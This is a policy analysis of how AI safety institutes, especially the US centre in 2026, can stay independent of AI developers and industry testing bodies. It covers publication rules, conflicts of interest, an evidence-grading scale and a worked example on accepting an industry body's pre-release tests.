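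An institute's most obvious reason to fear AI companies is that they can withdraw access to their models. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI safety institute the early access it had requested, which they had promised only months before. An institute may soften a report on a company because it wants to test the company's next model, even if the company never makes a threat.

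Some governments can resist this better than others. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that companies share models with Britain and the US partly because they are based there and those governments can put pressure on them. An institute in a country with no frontier developers has less bargaining power.

An institute can also become dependent on companies through its staff. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US centre as of July 2026, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Such experience makes people better testers. The prospect of a future job may be a bigger problem than loyalty to a former employer, because a tester who hopes to join a company has a reason to go easy on it.

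Reliance on company tools is harder to notice. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. This produces far more text than people can read, so testers use AI models to read it. If an institute uses a developer's model to look for faults in that developer's agents, the model may overlook the same mistakes the agents do. The institute should also use a second developer's model and have people read a random sample of the text.

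Tests borrowed from industry reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of specialists, many of whom thought that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies tend to test how well a model performs and whether it might embarrass them, so their tests can leave out harms that mostly affect other people.

### The US centre in 2026

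The US centre's recent difficulties have come mainly from its own government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July) and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November) describe most of the events below. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) covers the July resignation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. |
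| May | The Commerce Department takes down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. |
| June | Administration officials tell the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, becomes acting director. |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing. |
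| November | Two former officials tell the Associated Press that the centre's officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. |

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million and says Britain's institute has almost six times as much. Its figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the reports differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

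If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 33 of them and leave almost nothing for computing. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, still far below Britain's level, and write its duties into law.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, halted the centre's publications. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that they wanted the halt to last while the administration implemented its June executive order on testing. Officials had finished the testing framework required by the order by 1 August, but the centre had not resumed publishing when the Associated Press reported in November.

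The centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November, so the halt does not cover everything. But a hospital or a foreign government can't learn from testing guidance what the centre found when it tested a model. The testing process is also hard to examine. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The cyber director's office has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

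The request to report to the White House worries critics, who told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise the centre's findings or mute them to please the industry. Some officials thought the White House removed Burns because of its feud with Anthropic, and the administration could also toughen a report on a company it dislikes. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want an independent centre.

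Others argue that closeness to President Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because the centre has had little influence without it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5 just before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found that the centre's results had little effect on the decision. The new Super Intelligence Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Centre staff who could brief the force's leaders might at least be heard before the next such decision.

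Britain's experience also suggests that an institute can have access to political leaders and still publish results that embarrass developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI has continued to publish such results. But AISI belongs to a government department, so British ministers could probably stop it from publishing too.

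The more serious problem with the American arrangement is that it is informal, so nobody outside government can tell what the White House may request or change. A written agreement could let the White House ask for tests and see results early, but not alter them or delay them indefinitely. Close ties to the White House would not guarantee the centre funding, since Congress sets its budget.

In June, OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. It had already signed a letter in October 2024, with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, asking Congress to give the centre's predecessor a basis in law. Companies may prefer technical staff they know to security officials who could delay a release without explanation. That would be a legitimate reason to support the centre, but it would not show that OpenAI wants a strict examiner. OpenAI's support for the centre's right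 to publish without a company's consent would be better evidence of that.

A legal duty to publish may not be enough to protect a testing body. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, which reviews new weapons, must by law post its annual reports online. It has moved them to a site that requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports. That may be a real risk, but the office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, and critics see the removal as another way to reduce oversight. Congress still receives the reports, and an AI institute could also send each full report to a legislative committee on the day it is finished.

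### Five ways to deal with an industry body

An institute has at least five options for dealing with an industry body, not just joining or ignoring it, and each affects its independence differently.

| Form of engagement | Main benefit | Main risk | Choose it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying outside | The institute can criticise and publish freely | It learns about flaws and draft standards late | The body mainly lobbies, or demands secrecy that the institute cannot accept |
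| Observing | It sees drafts and disagreements early | Companies present its attendance as approval | It can publish objections and act on urgent dangers |
| Contributing technical work | Tests improve and staff keep up with the field | It hesitates to criticise a test it helped write | The project has an end date and a public result |
| Recognising the body's tests | The institute and developers save time | Industry's mistakes gain public authority | It can see full records and repeat any test |
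| Supervising the body | It can correct a weak standard | It defends the body to protect its own reputation | A law provides powers, money and a right of appeal |

Staying outside industry bodies suits a small institute, because a centre with a few dozen staff cannot send people to ten working groups but can still comment publicly on their drafts. It should stay out of any meeting where competitors might discuss prices or release dates, because an official's presence could make an unlawful agreement look respectable.

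The most detailed proposal for observer status covers the reverse case, in which companies want to join a public body. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in 2024 that the international network of institutes admit companies only as observers. Companies could give expert advice in particular working groups but would have no vote, and the network could exclude them from groups that set its priorities. It could also require them to honour their White House and Seoul pledges before admitting them.

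The same paper advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole network. The information is sensitive, some members have weaker security than others, and the network has no way to make companies cooperate. An institute that observes an industry body could set similar limits on its own involvement. It might attend meetings about test methods, skip discussions of lobbying strategy, and refuse confidential material that it could not use in an emergency.

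When an institute contributes technical work, a short project is safer than permanent membership. Adan and colleagues recommend time-limited groups for companies because any problems end with the project and help members decide whom to invite next time. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that the network start with a few specific projects and then develop a common approach to testing methods, with meetings perhaps every six months.

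CSIS also thought that members who contributed more should have more say. That may be fair among governments, but in an industry body it would give the richest companies control. Public institutes could keep up by sharing the work, with one of them joining a technical project and reporting to the rest. *Safer together*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues more generally that AI's reach across borders demands coordination.

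Recognition is the form of cooperation most likely to mislead the public. CSIS compares AI institutes to the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Carmakers advertise good ratings, and CSIS suggests AI companies could likewise advertise passing an institute's tests. However, the agency tests the cars itself. A car's frame also doesn't change after it leaves the factory, whereas a developer can update its model overnight.

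Britain's AISI does not designate any system as safe, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. An institute that recognises an industry test should be equally careful. It could confirm that a specific version of a product passed a specific test on a given date, and forbid the company from citing that result to claim that the product is safe.

Supervision needs legal powers that most institutes don't have. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain's institute to have the power to demand models, training data and documents, and wants both that institute and regulators to be able to block dangerous releases. It compares AI with medicines, where companies help regulators decide how to measure a drug's effects, but regulators decide whether companies can sell it.

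The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggests that fees or levies on industry may be necessary. The draft Great American AI Act would have had the US centre license private organisations that audit AI models, with up to $100 million in funding. With its present funding of $10 million, the centre might be supervising organisations richer than itself, such as METR.

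An institute can combine these forms. It might observe a body's meetings and help write its biology test while refusing to recognise its hacking test. It should make each decision separately, because otherwise companies could argue that an institute that helped write a test has already accepted it.

### Rules to agree in advance

An institute has more bargaining power before it joins a project than after it has committed staff and announced the partnership, so it should settle seven matters in writing before joining, beginning with its right to publish.

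A reasonable publication rule would give a company 14 days to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If the company did not respond, the institute would publish. The company could not have a conclusion removed just for being unfavourable, and the institute would state in the report where a removal had weakened the evidence. The same rule should apply to the government. A minister could delay publication for a fixed period on security grounds, but would have to record the reason and send the full report to a legislative committee.

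Staff and advisers should disclose their recent employers, shares, grants and job negotiations. Anyone with a stake in a developer should recuse themselves from decisions about that developer and its close competitors. Former employees could explain how a company's systems work, but they should not score its models. A rule like this could have let Burns lead the US centre while a deputy handled Anthropic, although a director with too many recusals would struggle to do the job.

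Organisations that advise an institute should disclose their interests too. The CSIS paper cites support from companies including Microsoft as evidence that industry wants the US institute to succeed, and discloses in a note at the end that Microsoft's support made the paper possible. Readers need to know about this support, although it does not make the paper's recommendations wrong.

The institute should keep a set of tests that it does not share with developers or the industry body. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that uses exclusive data to grade models. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. Secrecy protects a test from cheating but also hides bad questions, so an institute could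 retire and publish some questions each year and let outside specialists inspect the rest in confidence.

The institute should base every major finding on at least two sources that don't share a funder, a dataset or a method. For example, a company's logs and the institute's own test would count as two sources, but two reports based on the same logs would not. If a warning is urgent and the institute can find only one source, it should still publish the warning and state that it rests on a single source.

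Smaller developers should get the same terms as large ones, including the same notice before a test and the same time to respond. Industry groups argued in a 2024 letter to Congress that the US institute could help firms that cannot do thorough tests themselves compete on more equal terms. That will happen only if those firms can get a testing slot. The institute should set the order of testing by risk, so that a large company isn't tested sooner just because its staff know the testers.

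Universities and civil society groups need seats where an institute or industry body decides what to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute says current methods are particularly poor at assessing effects on minoritised communities, and a representative of those communities may notice a risk that engineers would overlook. These members should have votes, and they should be paid for their time because companies already pay their own staff to attend. They should also disclose any company funding.

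Finally, an exit clause should list the events that let the institute leave immediately. These might include trying to block a report, secretly substituting a different model, or misusing the institute's name in advertising. The institute should keep its data and its right to publish after it leaves. It should also check once a year which tests it could still run if the body closed, because an exit clause is of little use if the institute can no longer work alone.

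### Matching decisions to evidence

An institute will often have to act before its evidence meets all these rules. A scale can help it limit each decision to what the evidence supports.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bare company claim | Asking questions, or a short precaution if the claim is a warning | Any reassurance |
| 2 | A company's test, with the method and records of every run | Choosing what to test next | A public statement that the risk is low |
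| 3 | An outside evaluator's test, with no company veto over its conclusions | Public advice with stated limits, or a request for more safeguards | A decision to skip the institute's own test of a high-risk model |
| 4 | The institute's own test, with held-out questions | A published finding about that version, or advice to delay or restrict it | A lasting rule for the whole industry |
| 5 | Independent replication by a second body | Lasting restrictions, or a basis for formal standards | Conclusions about later versions |

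The grade applies to a particular claim, not to the organisation that makes it. An institute's informal opinion about a model it has not tested is no better than grade 1. An outside evaluator's report drops to grade 2 or lower if the company could veto its conclusions.

Replication requires different people, different questions and separate access to the model. Britain and the US tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, so their agreement did not qualify as grade 5. Even when two institutes work independently, they can make the same mistake, for example if neither gives the model enough time.

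Even replicated tests of a model can't establish that every product built on it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safeguards, and that safety also depends on how people use it. Andrew Strait, then one of the institute's associate directors, says in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that policymakers should be wary of basing policy on tests in such a new field.

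Weak evidence of a serious danger may still justify action, as long as the action is temporary. When Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5, the US government could have restricted the model for a week while the centre tested the flaw. The restriction would have ended automatically unless the test confirmed a serious danger, and Anthropic would have known what evidence could get its product restored. Five Democratic senators later made a similar complaint about predictability, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, and asked for a public framework based in law.

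### A request to replace the institute's test

Suppose an industry standards body, like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, asks an institute to accept the body's pre-release test in place of its own. The body, which developers fund, tests models for hacking, biological and deception risks. It argues that a second test would waste scarce experts' time and delay releases. The institute expects 30 new models in the next year and can fully test 12. The numbers in this example are invented.

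The institute first asks for the evidence. The body offers a score and a summary, which would be grade 1 or 2. After negotiation, the body agrees to provide full records of every run, including failures, but wants to approve anything the institute publishes about them. The institute refuses, and the body drops the condition. The test could now approach grade 3, although the developers still pay the people who run it.

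Next, the institute estimates what it would lose by giving up its own test. It assumes that the industry body's test catches 70 out of 100 dangerous models and that the institute's test catches 80.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The body's test alone | 30 |
| Both tests, if their mistakes are unrelated | 6 |
| Both tests, if the body's test catches nothing that the institute's test misses | 20 |

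If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, the institute's test would miss 20% of the 30 models that the body had missed, which is 6. If the institute stopped testing, the number of missed models would rise to 30, from between 6 and 20. However, keeping both tests would produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, up to 10% of safe models would fail at least one test and need further checks.

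This calculation leaves out other losses to the institute. Developers would have less reason to provide their models, and good testers might leave for jobs where they could still test. Within a few years the institute might not be able to tell whether the body's test was any good. The British government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it founded its institute because it believed governments needed technical expertise of their own. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies rely on internal systems and hired evaluators, and an institute that accepted the body's request in full would have no good answer.

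But refusing the body's tests outright would also be a mistake, because the institute has enough staff to test only 12 of the 30 models. It therefore divides the models by risk. It will decide which six are the most capable and test those itself. For the other 24, it will accept the body's tests but repeat them on six models chosen at random.

Suppose all 24 models pass the body's test and three of the passes are wrong. The table shows the chance that a random sample, such as the six repeats, includes at least one of those three.

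| Tests repeated, out of 24 | Chance of including a wrong pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 12 | 89% |

If the institute does six repeats a year, it has an 84% chance of including at least one wrong pass over two similar years. Its chance of discovering the problem would be lower, because its own test is sometimes wrong. The institute can improve its chances by adding a repeat whenever a result looks odd, such as when a model does much better than its predecessor on safety but about the same on everything else.

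The institute therefore rejects the request to replace its test and offers limited recognition for one year, on these conditions:

- The body provides full records and reports any change to its test before using it.
- The institute chooses which tests to repeat, without warning the body or the developer in advance.
- Smaller developers get the same test on the same terms, with fees in proportion to revenue.
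- Nobody may describe a pass as government approval or proof of safety.
- The institute publishes all disagreements between its results and the body's.
- Recognition ends after a year unless the institute renews it, or immediately if the body hides a failed run.

The body objects that the most capable models will still face two tests. The institute offers to run its test before release, during the same period as the body's, so the second test need not add much delay. If a developer refuses, an institute without legal powers cannot force the developer to hand over the model. The institute can announce that it has not tested the model and refuse to recognise the body's result. The government could also decline to buy models that the institute has not tested, which would give developers a commercial reason to agree.

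After a year, the institute reviews the repeated tests. If it finds one wrong pass, it should repeat more tests and investigate whether the cause could affect other models. If it finds several, or the body resists the investigation, it should withdraw recognition. If the results agree for two or three years, the institute could rely on the body for more of the routine tests. It should keep testing the most capable models itself, because a wrong pass for one of them could do the most harm.
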